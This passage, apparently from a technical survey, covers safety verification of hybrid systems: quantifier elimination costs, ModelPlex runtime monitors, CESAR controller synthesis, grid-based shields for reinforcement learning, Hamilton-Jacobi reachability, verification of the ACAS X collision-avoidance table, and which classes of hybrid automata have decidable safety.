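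The bound is often far too pessimistic. The braking example has three variables and two polynomials of degree at most two, and it needed 47 cells instead of 17 million. But James Davenport and Joos Heintz proved in 1988 that no method of quantifier elimination can avoid doubly exponential growth in every case. Davenport and England (2016), in *Need Polynomial Systems be Doubly-exponential?*, explain the construction. Let P(u, w) be a formula for u = f(w). Then

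    ∃z ∀u ∀w ( (u = z ∧ w = y) ∨ (u = x ∧ w = z)  →  P(u, w) )

is a formula for x = f(f(y)). It contains P only once, but the "for all" applies P to both steps, from y to z and from z to x. Putting the new formula in the place of P gives four applications of f, then eight, and so on. The formula grows by the same small amount each time, while the number of applications doubles. After ten rounds there are 1,024 applications, and if f is quadratic, the result has degree 2¹⁰²⁴. For a suitable f, every equivalent formula without quantifiers is enormous, and no algorithm can write an enormous formula quickly.

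### Cheaper special cases

Equations help a great deal, because the algorithm can ignore all the space where they are false. England and colleagues give an example with five variables, four equations and two inequalities. A decomposition by the signs of all six polynomials has 1,118,205 cells. Their method, which uses the equations, produces 113 cells in less than a second. Under some technical conditions, each equation reduces the n in the double exponent by one. This helps with monitors, which contain many equations between predicted and measured values. In the water tank's derivation, two such equations removed both "there exists" quantifiers without any decomposition.

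Another easier case is the existential theory of the reals, in which every quantifier is a "there exists" at the front of the formula. Many proof tasks take this form, because a claim about all states is true exactly when no counterexample exists. Deciding such formulas is still NP-hard, because the equation b(1 − b) = 0 forces b to be 0 or 1, which lets real arithmetic encode any Boolean satisfiability problem. But the problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, so exponential time is enough. The construction with f does not apply, because it needs "there exists" and "for all" to alternate.

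An algorithm with a better worst-case bound can still be slower on small problems. Hoon Hong estimated in 1991 that Collins's method would solve one tiny problem in less than a second, while the singly exponential algorithms of the time would need more than a million years.

Virtual substitution is a practical alternative when the quantified variable t has degree at most two. As t varies, the formula can change between true and false only at a root of one of its polynomials. "There exists a t" can therefore be replaced by tests at each root, just above each root, and at a point below all of them. The quadratic formula gives the roots, and fixed rules turn the resulting square roots back into polynomial conditions. This suits a car with constant acceleration, whose position is quadratic in time. But a substitution can raise the degree of the remaining variables, so the next quantifier may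 require cylindrical algebraic decomposition instead.

### The size of real monitors

Mitsch and Platzer compared two versions of ModelPlex. The older prototype splits the proof into branches and collects conditions from each, while the newer one, in KeYmaera X, rewrites a single formula in place. The table shows their results for controller monitors, with times in seconds and size as the number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators.

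| Case study | Size, older | Size, newer | Synthesis, older | Rechecking, older | Synthesis, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 20 | 12 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| Cruise control | 84 | 78 | 12.7 | over 1,000 | 3.3 |
| Ground robot | 121 | 108 | 23.5 | over 1,000 | 23.4 |
| Speed limit | 2,452 | 163 | 0.6 | 204.9 | 2.1 |
| European train control | 153 | not listed | not listed | not listed | not listed |

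The newer method made the speed-limit monitor 15 times smaller, but this is not typical. The older method repeated nearly the same conditions in each branch. For cruise control and the robot, Mathematica, a commercial algebra program, then removed the repetition and made the formulas about ten times smaller, which left little for the newer method to remove. Mathematica did not shrink the speed-limit monitor. The older method's synthesis time of 0.6 seconds for that monitor is also misleading, because it excludes the work of a person who carried out 247 of the 377 proof steps by hand. The newer method needed no manual steps.

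Proving a monitor correct can take far longer than running it. Nobody had verified Mathematica's simplifications, so the older prover had to prove afterwards that each simplified monitor was still correct. For cruise control, this took more than 15 minutes, although a processor can evaluate the formula's 84 operators in well under a microsecond. The newer method builds the proof along with the monitor, so it needs no recheck.

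Monitors that include the physics are larger. With the older method, the model monitor has 1,111 operators for cruise control and 19,850 for the speed limit. Even the speed-limit monitor takes only about 20 microseconds to evaluate at a billion operations per second. For the tank, however, the newer method produces a longer model monitor than the older one, with 58 operators against 32.

### Synthesizing the safe conditions

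ModelPlex starts from a finished model, in which somebody has already found the condition G for accelerating. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) also automates the search for such conditions. The user supplies the possible actions, the differential equations and the safety condition, but leaves blanks for the starting condition and the test before each action. CESAR fills in the blanks, aiming for tests that permit as much as possible.

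The best possible answer can be defined through a game. In each round, a perfect controller picks an action, and an opponent decides how long the motion lasts before the next round and when the game ends. The largest safe set contains every state from which the controller can always win. An action is permitted if it is certain to keep the machine in this set until the next decision.

This description is only implicit, because the game has no limit on the number of rounds. Using it directly would mean solving the game at runtime. The axioms of the logic can turn a game without loops into real arithmetic, at least when the differential equations are solvable, but they cannot fully unroll a loop with no limit on its rounds. There may also be no arithmetic formula that describes the optimal set.

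CESAR therefore makes the game harder for the controller. In the simplest version, the controller must choose one action and keep it forever. Braking again and again has the same effect as braking once without interruption, so the loop disappears. For a train that must stop before a point e, with position p, this gives

    e − p > v²/(2B)

Apart from the strict inequality, this invariant is the same as the car's, and the test for accelerating follows from it in the same way. Any state from which the controller wins the harder game is also safe in the original game, so the restriction can reduce the controller's freedom but cannot make it unsafe.

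One permanent action is not always enough. In another example, a robot can move only left or down, at a fixed speed, through a horizontal corridor that has a side passage leading down and a dead end to the left of it. A robot to the right of the passage has to move left first and then down, because it would hit a wall if it moved down immediately or kept moving left. CESAR finds this strategy when it allows one change of action, provided the robot cannot overshoot the opening between two decisions. If the passage is 2 metres wide and the robot moves at 1 metre per second, it must be able to decide more often than every 2 seconds. Allowing a second change adds no new states, so the search stops. The dead end remains excluded because a robot there cannot move right to get out.

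CESAR solved all eight benchmark problems, and KeYmaera X proved every solution safe:

| Problem | Synthesis | Proof check | Optimal | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 14 s | 9 s | yes | braking distance |
| Sled | 20 s | 8 s | yes | the safe side depends on the position |
| Intersection | 49 s | 44 s | yes | stop before it or get across |
| Parachute | 46 s | 8 s | no | non-solvable equations |
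| Robot on arcs | 26 s | 9 s | no | non-solvable equations |
| Coolant | 49 s | 20 s | yes | needs a change of action |
| Corridor | 20 s | 8 s | yes | needs a change of action |
| Power station | 26 s | 17 s | yes | needs two changes of action |

The synthesis was automatic, but Kabra and colleagues did the optimality tests by hand. The two solutions that are not optimal rely on differential invariants. For the parachute, CESAR requires that the person is falling no faster than the terminal velocity, and that the terminal velocity is below the permitted landing speed. This condition does not include height, so it excludes a person who is close enough to the ground to land before exceeding that speed.

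Quantifier elimination remains the bottleneck. For the robot on arcs, which must avoid a single point, one intermediate condition filled several lines although it only meant "the robot is not at that point". The next elimination took 70 milliseconds with the short version of this condition, but with the long version, which contains many more polynomials for the algorithm to compare, it had not finished when the whole run reached its 20-minute limit. CESAR now simplifies after almost every step, which shortened the final solution by 92% for the coolant problem but only 5% for the parachute.

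### Solvers and verified arithmetic

Current solvers avoid building a complete decomposition whenever they can. The solver Z3 uses NLSAT, a method Dejan Jovanović and Leonardo de Moura published in 2012. NLSAT chooses values for the variables one at a time. When no value works for the next variable, it computes a cell around the failed choice in which the same conflict occurs, excludes the whole cell and continues. The description of this cell is called the "explanation" of the conflict, and finding it can take a lot of computation. *More is Less* (2025) speeds up explanations by adding polynomials, even though extra polynomials usually make decomposition slower. *Projective Delineability for Single Cell Construction* (2025) also concerns the construction of such cells.

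The solver cvc5 uses coverings instead. It collects intervals of impossible values for a variable until they cover the whole real line, which proves that no value works. The intervals overlap, so some are often redundant, and *Optimising Cylindrical Algebraic Coverings for use in SMT* (2026) treats choosing which to keep as a set covering problem. These methods were designed for existential questions, but *A Variant of Non-uniform Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition for Real Quantifier Elimination* (2025) applies the idea of local cells to full elimination. Even with these methods, elimination remains doubly exponential in the worst case, because the answer itself can be that large.

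A safety proof also depends on the arithmetic being correct. KeYmaera X has a small trusted core for its logic, but it relies on outside programs such as Mathematica for quantifier elimination, and a bug there could make a false theorem appear proved. Cyril Cohen and Assia Mahboubi verified quantifier elimination for the reals in the proof assistant Coq in 2012, and Katherine Kosaian, Yong Kiam Tan and Platzer did so in Isabelle/HOL in 2023. The Isabelle algorithm builds partly on Tarski's original method, so it cannot replace a fast solver. In Lean, *Formalizing Wu-Ritt Method in Lean 4* (2026) verifies a method for systems of polynomial equations. It does not cover inequalities, which safety conditions need, and extracting an executable program is still future work.

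For some claims, an untrusted program can supply evidence that is easy to check. The braking polynomial from the example can be written as

    t² − vt + d  =  (t − v/2)² + (d − v²/4)

A square is never negative, so the whole expression is never negative if v² ≤ 4d. A proof assistant only has to multiply out the right side to confirm this, however long it took to find the identity.

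## Why not check every state?

A computer could round position, speed and every other variable to finitely many values and check every combination, instead of reasoning about infinitely many states in one formula. This requires no solvable equations and no clever invariant. Many shields for reinforcement learning use this method, and it works well for small systems.

### A shield from a game

The standard construction comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). The paper's example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A controller trained to save energy opens and closes the inlet valve. The open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

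The construction has four steps:

- **Abstraction.** An automaton, which consists of finitely many states and rules for moving between them, describes how the tank can behave. It may allow more than the real tank does, but never less.
- **Specification.** Another automaton keeps track of the safety rules, for example how long ago the valve last switched.
- **Game.** The two automata run side by side, which gives a game with 602 states. In each round the environment chooses what happens to the water level, within the limits of the abstraction, and the controller chooses a valve setting. The controller loses if it ever breaks a rule.
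- **Solution.** The algorithm removes the states that break a rule, then the states from which the environment can force the game into a removed state, and so on until it finds no more.

The shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to lead to a remaining state. For the tank, it blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres. Given only the information in the abstraction, the shield blocks no more actions than necessary.

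### The algorithm on a small grid

The car that must stop before a line can also be modelled on a grid. Its distance to the line is a whole number d from 0 to 7, and its speed is a whole number v from 0 to 3. In each round the car either speeds up by 1, to at most 3, or slows down by 1, to at least 0, and then moves forward by its new speed. It loses if d becomes negative.

The grid has 32 states. At first, all of them count as safe.

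- **Round 1** removes the states in which even braking takes the car over the line at once. From d = 0 and v = 2, for example, the car slows to 1 and ends up at −1. The states (0, 3) and (1, 3) go for the same reason.
- **Round 2** removes (2, 3). Braking leads from there to (0, 2), which is no longer on the list, and speeding up leads over the line.
- **Round 3** removes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

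In the result below, a number is the round in which a state was removed, "b" means the shield permits only braking, and "+" means it permits both actions.

    distance   0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7
    speed 3    1  1  2  b  b  b  +  +
    speed 2    1  b  b  b  b  b  +  +
    speed 1    b  b  b  +  +  +  +  +
    speed 0    b  +  +  +  +  +  +  +

The boundary is a coarse version of the braking parabola, found without any algebra.

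The game treats the environment as an opponent that always makes the worst possible move. If the brakes may fail in any round and leave the speed unchanged, the opponent makes them fail every time, and after eight rounds of removals only the stationary car is left. Some tools therefore work with probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that computes the risk of every action in every state of a small grid world and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 1% or 0.1%. With such a shield, an agent that might slip into lava did so only a few times during training, while an unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping.

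### Counting the cells

Real machines need more variables and finer steps. With 100 values per variable, a single pass over the grid takes this long:

| Variables | Example | Cells | Time at a billion cells per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | position and heading of a car | 10⁶ | a thousandth of a second |
| 6 | the same car with its forward, sideways and turning speeds | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
| 12 | position, velocity, orientation and rotation of a drone | 10²⁴ | 32 million years |

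Checking every state is far harder for a controller that works from camera images, because every pixel is a variable. A greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 pixels, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10^16,992 possible images. Nearly all of these are noise that no camera will ever record, but nobody has a formula that separates them from the rest.

### What happens between the grid points

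Checking every grid point does not verify the states in between, since a neural network could brake at every grid point and accelerate halfway between two of them. Ruling this out requires a bound on how fast the network's output can change as the state changes.

Suppose the rates of change at two states a distance r apart differ by at most L·r, for some constant L. By Grönwall's inequality, two motions that start r apart are then at most r·e^(LT) apart after time T. So if the motion from a grid point stays at least m away from every unsafe state until time T, all starting points within m·e^(−LT) of that grid point are also safe until time T. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses Grönwall's inequality in one of its proofs.

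Take the distance between two states to be the largest difference in any one variable. Cells of width h are then fine enough if h ≤ 2m·e^(−LT). With n variables that each cover a range R, the number of cells is

    ( R · e^(LT) / (2m) )ⁿ

For R = 10, m = 0.1, L = 1 per second and T = 3 seconds, this comes to about 1,000 values per variable, or 10¹⁸ cells for six variables. Halving the safety margin m multiplies the number of cells by 64, and increasing T by one second multiplies it by about 400.

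The constant L has to cover the controller as well as the physics. A controller that jumps from full throttle to full braking has no such constant where it switches. The alternative is to treat each cell as a whole. In *Uppaal Coshy*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) draw an arrow from one cell to another if any state in the first can lead to any state in the second. A shield that wins the game on these cells is also correct for the continuous system. But the game also includes motions that no real machine can make, and wider cells allow more of these motions.

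The car brakes at 5 metres per second squared and its controller decides every tenth of a second, so each braking step reduces the speed by 0.5 metres per second. If the speed cells are 1 metre per second wide, a car travelling at between 1 and 2 metres per second slows to between 0.5 and 1.5, and may still be in the same cell. The opponent can keep it there forever, as if the brakes kept failing, so the algorithm removes every cell with a moving car. To prevent this, the speed cells must be at most 0.5 metres per second wide, and standing still needs its own cell. A controller that decides ten times as often needs speed cells a tenth as wide.

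The distance cells cause a milder problem. In each round, the opponent can round the car's position up to the next cell. Braking from 20 metres per second takes 40 rounds, so the errors add up:

| Width of distance cells | Braking distance in the game |
|---|---|
| 1 m | 60 m |
| 10 cm | 42 m |
| 1 cm | 40.2 m |
| (no grid) | 40 m |

All these grids are safe, but the coarsest makes the car brake 20 metres too early, and the finest needs 100 times as many cells.

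### Shields for continuous systems

Uppaal Coshy automates this method for hybrid systems with random behaviour. Computing every possible successor of a cell is infeasible for such general models, so Brorholt and colleagues simulate the system from a few evenly spaced points in each cell. They also merge neighbouring cells with the same permitted actions into larger regions, so that the shield fits on a small device. Their results were:

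| Model | Cells | Time to find the shield | Regions after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 82 s | 60 |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 1,430 s | 571 |
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 |
| Bouncing ball, energy instead of height | 1,300 | 5 s | 79 |

The voltage converter took longest because its behaviour is so random that each sample point needed 20 simulations. Brorholt and colleagues ran 10,000 trials for each of the first four shields and saw no unsafe run. The shields are still unproved because the simulations can miss a transition that starts between sample points.

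The last two rows concern the same ball, which a player must hit from time to time to keep it bouncing. On a coarser grid of heights and speeds, the shield becomes more restrictive or permits nothing at all. Replacing height with the ball's mechanical energy cuts the number of cells by a factor of 1,100. Energy stays constant while the ball is in the air, so the ball doesn't drift across cell boundaries along the energy axis and rounding errors don't build up. As with a differential invariant, someone must first find such a quantity.

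Other tools, such as PESSOA and SCOTS, build a finite abstraction of a control system, solve the game on it and translate the solution back into a continuous controller. *Flexible Computational Pipelines for Robust Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2019) reports that both have severe bottlenecks when a system has many variables or is nonlinear. A few kinds of continuous system have an exact finite abstraction, called a finite bisimulation, but for most continuous systems the only way to make the abstraction more accurate is to use a finer grid.

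### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Engineers who want the largest possible safe set often use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. This method also uses a grid, but it stores a number V at each point instead of a yes or no. V is the closest the machine will come to the unsafe states within a given time, under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbances. Distances inside the unsafe set count as negative. Wherever V is zero or less, a disturbance can force an accident. These states form the backward reachable tube, which a shield has to keep the machine out of.

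The computation starts with V equal to the present distance from the unsafe states and works backwards in time. Let f(x, u, d) be the rate of change of the state x under control u and disturbance d, and let p be the gradient of V, which the program estimates from neighbouring grid points. The best rate of change of V that the controller can guarantee is

    H(x, p)  =  max over u, min over d, of  p · f(x, u, d)

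In each time step Δt, the program replaces V with V + Δt · min(0, H), so V falls wherever no control can keep the machine from getting closer to danger.

Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, put the practical limit at about five variables. Hardware and software have improved a great deal since then. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, wrote a solver that recomputes the whole tube while a robot is moving. On one workstation graphics card, two pursuit problems took the following times:

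| Variables | Points per variable | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 132,651 | 9 ms |
| 3 | 101 | 1,030,301 | 102 ms |
| 4 | 31 | 923,521 | 16 ms |
| 4 | 51 | 6,765,201 | 222 ms |

Doubling the resolution with three variables produced 8 times as many cells but made the computation 11 times slower, because a finer grid also needs shorter time steps. Weekly and Bayen describe a limit of four variables and say that they have only improved the constant factors. A grid with 51 points for each of six variables would have 17.6 billion cells. At four bytes each, they would take up 70 gigabytes, more than the card's 20 gigabytes of memory.

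Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, computed V in advance for a racing car on a whole track. With a simple three-variable model, this took over 38 hours on older hardware. A realistic six-variable model took over 115 hours, even on a coarser grid. The six-variable result filled 2.4 gigabytes, which at four bytes per value is room for about 29 points per variable. In the simulated race, the car crashed before finishing three laps because values interpolated between such widely spaced points were too inaccurate.

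Computing V on a grid gives a numerical approximation, not a proof. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that an exact result would need infinitely fine steps in space and time. For a system with several modes, such as the gaits of a walking robot, the amount of computation also grows with the square of the number of modes. Weekly and Bayen compared their solver with an established one on a problem with four variables, and their tube was about 7% smaller. The two programs handled the edge of the grid and numerical smoothing differently, and the difference fell below 1% once these settings matched. Both sets of choices are reasonable, so a state near the tube's boundary can count as safe in one program and unsafe in the other.

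### The ACAS X table

The largest enumeration in this field concerns the collision avoidance system ACAS X, which looks up its advice to pilots, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", in an enormous table of scores. An optimization program computed the table from a probabilistic model of flight. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked every grid point of this table for almost all types of advice. The number of points is a product:

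| Quantity | Values |
|---|---|
| Direction of relative horizontal motion | 187 |
| Relative horizontal speed | 37 |
| Horizontal distance | 101 |
| Vertical speed of each aircraft | 25 × 25 |
| Vertical distance | 45 |
| Current advice and whether the pilot seems to follow it | 33 |
| **Total** | **648,591,384,375** |

Simulating all possible futures from each of these points would have been infeasible, so Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, to prove a theorem about a hybrid system with two aircraft. For each piece of advice, the theorem gives a region of positions and speeds in which a pilot who follows the advice avoids a near collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The first formula for this region contained three "for all" quantifiers. Jeannin and colleagues worked out the region's boundary by hand from the parabolas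 and straight lines of the flight path, rather than eliminating the quantifiers automatically, and proved in KeYmaera that this boundary describes the same region as the formula. Checking each grid point then took only a few arithmetic comparisons.

If the pilot reacts after three seconds, the table gives advice that is not provably safe at 15,160,434,734 points (2.3%), even though safe advice exists there. If the pilot reacts immediately, the number is 15,639,730,729 (2.4%). The other points include situations in which no advice can be proved to help, so not all of them are safe.

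In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing and would have passed through the other's altitude in time, but the table advises the pilot not to climb. The aircraft levels off and comes within 67 feet of the other vertically about 20 seconds later. A major cause was an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing in the table, which the developers began to improve. Many other counterexamples are less alarming because the theorem assumes that both aircraft fly straight and that the pilot follows the same advice forever, whereas ACAS X can correct its advice a few seconds later.

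The comparison covers only the grid points, but in flight the system interpolates between them. Jeannin and colleagues show that interpolation can select advice in the middle of a cell that is not the best choice at any of its corners. The grid points are 50 feet apart near the other aircraft's altitude, but the outermost step is 4,000 feet. The proved regions are formulas, so they also apply between the grid points. In 2015, however, there was still no way to determine which advice the interpolation selects throughout each of hundreds of billions of cells.

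### Ways to shrink the state space

Symbolic model checking stores a set of states as a formula or a decision diagram instead of a list. In the small grid example, the removed states are those with d < v(v − 1)/2, and this formula is just as short for a grid with a trillion cells. But the size of the description is hard to predict, because some sets have no short one, and the usual decision diagrams grow exponentially even for multiplication. The algorithm in *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications* (2018) saves work differently, by using coarse cells where they suffice and computing fine ones only where needed.

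If a system's six variables form three independent pairs, three grids of 100² cells can replace one grid of 100⁶, reducing a trillion cells to 30,000. Chen and Tomlin prove that the full solution can be reconstructed exactly from such parts, provided they don't influence each other. In most machines they do. For connected parts, *Abstractions for Symbolic Controller Synthesis are Composable* (Kim and Arcak, 2018) builds the abstraction of a large system from small modules. Building it this way takes less computation, but the game that remains to be solved is still large.

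Splitting helps little if the problem is small. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) divides an area into parts, computes a shield for each and permits only the actions that all relevant shields permit. For one obstacle course, a single shield covered 37 states and took 1 second, while the compositional version had 26 states and took 2 seconds. The agent in this problem cannot see exactly where it is, so the shield must account for sets of possible positions, and even 37 states have 137 billion subsets.

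Alshiekh and colleagues stress that variables irrelevant to safety do not add to the computation a shield requires. Their water tank has a heater whose energy use the learning algorithm has to discover, but the shield leaves it out. Similarly, a shield for a car that drives by camera needs only the distance and the speed instead of 10^16,992 images. This moves the difficulty to the sensors, which must measure the distance reliably. Leaving out the wrong variable is also dangerous. Uppaal Coshy gives every omitted variable a fixed default value, and Brorholt and colleagues warn that this can make the shield unsound.

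A machine is in one state at a time, so a program can examine just the states it could soon reach. Gould and colleagues enclose the possible states of their racing car in a box and calculate how fast each face of the box can move. For instance, the upper limit of the position advances at the highest speed in the box. This takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary simulation, and an extra variable adds only two faces. Their planner tries 1,024 random sequences of steering and throttle about 60 times per second, and discards every sequence whose box touches the edge of the track.

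In 540 simulated races with disturbances, the car crashed 26 times with this check, compared with 141 times without it. In 25 of the 26 crashes, the car had started so close to the edge that it probably could not have been saved. A real model car completed 35 laps without a crash. But unlike a shield from a solved game, this check covers only the next 0.6 seconds. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from a wall, would pass the check even though it needs 40 metres to stop. The planner can also miss a safe manoeuvre if it is not among the 1,024 it tries.

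**Learned approximations.** A neural network can learn the function V without a grid. Training adjusts the network until it satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at random sample points, which remains practical with many more variables. But the network may be wrong between the samples, so the original problem returns. Solanki and colleagues solve it by proving a bound on the error. If the network violates the equation by at most ε₂ everywhere, and its value at the final time T is off by at most ε₁, its error at time t is at most

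    ε₁ + ε₂(T − t)

A shield that adds this amount as a safety margin is correct even though the network is not exact. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations* (2026) derives bounds of a similar form for systems with random disturbances, using one function that lies below the true value and another that lies above it.

To establish ε₁ and ε₂, a solver has to show that no state violates them, which is slow. Solanki and colleagues tested their method on an object with two variables, position and velocity, and a network with 16 neurons. Certifying a total error of 0.30 took 23 minutes. The solver then took only 22 seconds to find a state that violated the next target, 0.27. After the network was trained further near that state, the solver certified 0.27 in 46 minutes and 0.243 in another 92 minutes, but the network never reached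 0.2187.

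## For which hybrid systems can safety be decided at all?

A grid usually only approximates a continuous system, but some classes of hybrid system have an exact finite version, so an algorithm can settle every safety question about them. Other classes are undecidable, which means that no algorithm halts with the correct answer for every member. An individual member may still have a short safety proof, as the car does.

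Most of the results concern hybrid automata, another notation for hybrid systems. A hybrid automaton is a finite graph of modes, such as "valve open" and "valve closed", each with its own differential equations. An edge allows a jump to another mode when its guard, a condition on the variables, is true. The jump may also reset variables, giving them new values.

If real arithmetic can express the solutions, then "the automaton reaches an unsafe state within k jumps" is a formula that Tarski's procedure can decide. A program that tries k = 0, 1, 2 and so on will therefore eventually find any accident, but it will run forever if the system is safe. To decide safety for a class of systems, we also need a way to end the search when there is no accident.

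### Clocks

In a timed automaton, every variable is a clock that runs at rate 1. Guards compare clocks with whole numbers, and a jump may reset clocks to zero. The rule that a valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds needs one clock.

A state is a pair of a mode and a list of real numbers, so there are infinitely many states, but most differences between them do not matter. Suppose there are two clocks, x and y, and the guards compare them only with 0 or 1. We can predict which guards will become true, and in what order, if we know whether each clock is at 0, between 0 and 1, at 1 or above 1, and, when both are between 0 and 1, which is larger or whether they are equal. These distinctions divide the plane of clock values into 18 regions: 4 points, 9 line segments or half-lines, and 5 open areas, including the triangles on either side of the diagonal x = y.

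Any two states in the same region pass through the same regions in the same order and can make the same jumps. Such a division is a finite bisimulation, meaning that if one state in a region can move to another region, every state in the first region can too. A search through the finite graph of regions then answers the safety question exactly, provided that no region mixes safe and unsafe states. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of clocks, and the safety problem is PSPACE-complete.

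### Rates that lie between bounds

Real quantities rarely change at exactly rate 1. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, study rectangular automata, where each mode only gives an interval for each variable's rate. In their example, the level of a tank falls at 2 to 4 centimetres per second or rises at 1 to 3, depending on a valve. They prove that safety is decidable, again in PSPACE, under two conditions:

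- **No comparison.** Guards never compare two variables whose rates differ.
- **Initialisation.** Whenever a jump changes a variable's rate interval, it also gives the variable a new value.

The proof translates the automaton into a timed one. A variable with a rate between 1 and 3 becomes two variables, one that follows the lowest possible value at rate 1 and one that follows the highest at rate 3. Every value in between is possible, so the two ends describe the whole set. If a guard requires at least 5, the jump is possible when the upper end has reached 5, and the lower end then moves up to 5 if it was below. Dividing a variable with the constant rate 3 by 3 gives a clock with rate 1. An automaton with n variables becomes a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks.

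The change of units explains both conditions. Two variables in different units cannot be compared directly, and a variable whose rate changed partway through would need two units at once.

An ordinary tank violates initialisation because its level stays the same when the valve moves. If the valve always switches at exactly 10 centimetres, the model can satisfy the condition by setting the level to 10 at that moment, without changing the tank's behaviour. But a controller that acts at fixed times switches at unpredictable levels. Resetting the level to an arbitrary value in some interval around the true one is still a correct approximation, but it adds motions that the tank cannot make, so it may produce false alarms.

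### A computer made of clocks

A reduction from counter machines shows that both conditions are close to the limit of what is decidable. A two-counter machine is a program with finitely many instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. It can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 and test whether a counter is zero. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that such machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can determine whether a given machine halts.

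A hybrid program can simulate a counter machine without any continuous dynamics, because a loop may contain assignments like c := c + 1 and tests like ?c = 0. Clocks can't count this way, since a jump can only reset them. But clocks and one variable z that grows at rate 2 can together simulate a counter machine if guards may compare z with the clocks.

Let one clock mark the seconds by returning to zero whenever it reaches 1. A counter with the value n is a clock x that shows 2⁻ⁿ at every tick. A counter at 0 shows 1, and a counter at 3 shows 0.125. The instructions work as follows:

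- **Keep the value.** The automaton resets x when x reaches 1. This happens 2⁻ⁿ seconds before the next tick, so at the tick x shows 2⁻ⁿ again.
- **Add 1.** At a moment of its choice, the automaton resets both z and a spare clock w. At the next tick it requires z = x. Since z is always twice w, the test succeeds only if w is half of x. From then on, w represents the counter.
- **Subtract 1.** The automaton resets z together with x, so z is twice x at the tick. It resets w at a moment of its choice and requires w = z at the tick.
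- **Test for zero.** The automaton checks whether x = 1 at the tick.

For a counter at 3, adding 1 requires a reset 0.0625 seconds before the tick. If the automaton chooses 0.1 seconds instead, z is 0.2 and x is 0.125 at the tick, so the run cannot continue.

If the mode "halt" is the only unsafe one, the automaton is safe exactly when the counter machine never halts, so an algorithm that decided safety for all such automata would also decide the halting problem. The question is undecidable only because the loop can run for an unlimited number of rounds. The dynamics are simple, with solutions x + t and z + 2t, each round has an exact monitor, and Tarski's procedure can check any fixed number of rounds.

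Henzinger and colleagues prove this for a single extra variable with any constant rate other than 1. If guards may not compare such variables but initialisation fails, a single stopwatch is enough to make safety undecidable, where earlier proofs needed three. A stopwatch either runs at rate 1 or stops and keeps its value. Models with stopwatches are common because a scheduler needs one to record how long a task has run if other tasks can interrupt it.

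### Constant velocities in the plane and in space

Some systems have no resets, so the position never jumps. In one type, a point moves across a plane divided into finitely many polygons. Its velocity is fixed within each polygon, and its direction changes abruptly at the borders. Oded Maler and Amir Pnueli proved in 1993 that an algorithm can decide whether such a point will reach a given target.

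The proof relies on the fact that a path in the plane cannot cross itself. Once the path returns to a border, it has to keep spiralling inwards or outwards, and eventually it crosses the same borders in the same order forever. Each lap then moves the path from position s on a border to a·s + b, where a and b are constants. If a lap leads from s to s/2 + 1, for example, a path that starts at 0 returns at 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. It approaches 2 without reaching it, so the spiral gets past a target at 1.9 on this border but never as far as one at 2.1. The algorithm can compute such limits instead of following the path forever.

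In three dimensions, a path can pass over itself, and Eugene Asarin, Maler and Pnueli used this in 1995 to prove that the same problem is undecidable there. The two coordinates of a point on a flat surface can store two stacks of binary digits as fractions such as 0.1011. Slanted borders halve or double these fractions, which adds or removes a digit, and the third dimension provides room to lead the paths back to the right places. The system can therefore simulate a machine with two stacks, which can do anything a Turing machine can. A robot that crosses a floor with one fixed velocity per zone belongs to a decidable class, but a drone that flies in the same way does not.

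### Resets that forget the past

Another decidable class allows much richer motion but severely restricts the jumps. In *O-Minimal Hybrid Systems*, Lafferriere, Pappas and Sastry (2000) require the continuous state after each jump to come from a set fixed for that jump, regardless of the state before it. The flows, guards and other sets must be definable in an o-minimal theory, a language in which every definable set of real numbers is a finite union of points and intervals.

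Real arithmetic is o-minimal, even with the exponential function added. Real arithmetic with sine over the whole real line is not o-minimal, because sine has infinitely many isolated zeros. This rules out a damped pendulum, which crosses its rest position infinitely often.

Lafferriere and colleagues prove that every o-minimal hybrid system has a finite bisimulation. Brihaye and Michaux (2005) explain that the discrete and continuous parts can be separated because, once the system enters a mode, its possible futures depend only on the entry set. Within a mode, each path passes through the relevant sets in a finite sequence. O-minimality also sets a single limit on the length of these sequences for all paths, so only finitely many sequences are possible, and they can be used to sort the states into classes.

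A thermostat that switches at exactly 19 and 21 degrees fits this description. The temperature follows an exponential, and at each switch the model can reset the temperature to a fixed value, 19 or 21, that it already has. The car before the line does not fit, because it keeps its position and speed when it changes from accelerating to braking.

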